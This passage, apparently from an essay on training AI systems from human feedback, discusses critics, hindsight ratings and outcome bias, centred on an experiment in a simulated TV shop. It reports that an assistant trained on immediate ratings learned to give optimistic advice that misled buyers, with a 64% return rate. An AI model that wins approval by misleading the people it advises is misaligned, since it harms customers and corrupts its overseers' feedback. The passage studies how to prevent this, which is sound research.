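The two figures are equal when x is 0.5, at 17.5 each. A critic that exposed 40% of the missed mistakes would help users considerably, but the more harmful chatbot would still come out ahead. The critic might also share the raters' gaps in knowledge, which would make x small. If its developer trained it to write critiques that raters found convincing, the critiques could have the original problem.

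Lang and colleagues mention combining many easy judgments based on partial information with a few laborious ones based on full information. The pharmacist's check of 20 accepted answers works this way. The method requires someone who can find out the truth with reasonable effort, which is easier for drug interactions than for advice about a marriage.

### Asking for the verdict afterwards

A developer can ask raters for their judgment after they know what an output did, instead of helping them predict it. Liang and colleagues tried this in their imaginary shop. A customer wants a television with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The assistant can see which televisions have it, but the customer has to ask. His result is 0 if he buys nothing and −1 if he buys a television without the feature. If he buys one that has it, his result is the price of the cheapest suitable television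 divided by what he paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 gives 0.8.

A customer who rates the conversation right after it ends has to guess whether the purchase will suit him, and the assistant's words influence that guess. Training on these ratings therefore rewards optimistic advice. Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the purchase and its result before collecting the rating. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors do not depend on what the assistant told the customer. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand always breaks down, the assistant will learn to recommend other brands, but not to talk customers out of noticing the breakdown.

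A language model provided the ratings, as in the earlier training, but Liang and colleagues tested the resulting assistants on 200 people. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return it.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
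| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average result for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received similar immediate ratings, with the worse one slightly ahead. The second assistant was clearly better in the later ratings. It also did better on tests of truthfulness outside the shop, although it had been trained only on shopping.

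These results are encouraging, but a shop is a favourable setting because a television either has the feature or does not. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. Their experiment with people was also limited because participants who bought nothing learned nothing new. Someone wrongly told by an assistant that no television in the shop was suitable would have stayed satisfied.

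Raters who judge with hindsight also miss dangers that rarely cause harm. Suppose a chatbot tells parents that they can leave a baby alone in the bath for a minute, and following this advice leads to a death once in 10,000 times. If a thousand raters each learned what happened to one family, there is about a 90% chance that none would hear of a death. They would probably approve of the advice, whereas a sensible rater who didn't know the results would have condemned it immediately. A developer could tell the raters the odds as well as the result, but participants in the outcome-bias experiments also knew the odds, and the results still swayed them.

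When harms are common, outcome bias does less damage in training than in judging a single person. If raters condemn the heart operation whenever the patient dies and approve of it whenever he lives, each condemnation is unfair to the physician. But over many patients, 92% of the verdicts will be favourable, which accurately reflects the risk. A developer who only wants to know how often a kind of advice turns out badly can use such verdicts, as long as nobody treats a single verdict as proof that an answer was careless.

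### Hindsight and remorse

A judgment made in hindsight resembles remorse because both come after the optimism of the moment has passed. The first plumber felt fine driving home early, and a customer feels fine leaving the shop with the wrong television. Both may change their minds when they learn what happened, but they may also give too much weight to luck.

The customer later regrets her purchase and may disapprove of the assistant, but this is not remorse, since she has usually done nothing wrong. If a human salesman had misled her, he might feel remorse. Hindsight ratings, unlike remorse, therefore come from the person who bears the consequences rather than the person who caused them.

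Simulated hindsight is closer to the remorse people expect than to the remorse they feel. Before the first Sunday she stayed at home, Ruth could have imagined the old man waiting for someone to come. If that had made her go, she would have had the benefit of remorse without first doing wrong. Similarly, a developer who simulates the results of bad advice can train a model to avoid it before a real customer relies on it. Both methods work only if the imagined or simulated consequences are realistic, so imagining the old man asleep would not have helped Ruth.

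### Why the raters may still disagree

Information about consequences brings raters closer to Firth's fully informed observer. It can settle disagreements caused by ignorance, such as disagreements about whether two drugs are safe together, but not necessarily differences in values. Research on partial observation mostly leaves these differences out. Lang and colleagues assume a single rater whose values never change, and Liang and colleagues told each participant what the product had to do.

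Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to move her elderly father into a care home. Two raters judge the advice by its effects on his safety and his company, but the first cares twice as much about safety and the second twice as much about company. At first, both believe that the move will improve his safety by 3 points and make no difference to his company. Their scores are

> First rater: 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6
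>
> Second rater: 1 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 3

so both approve. They then learn that he is indeed safer, but that he has lost touch with his friends, which reduces his company by 4 points:

> First rater: 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2
>
> Second rater: 1 × 3 − 2 × 4 = −5

The first rater still approves and the second now disapproves. They had agreed only because neither of them knew how lonely he would be. A more detailed simulation of his life in the care home would not make them agree again, because they disagree about how much his loneliness matters compared with his safety, not about what happens to him there.
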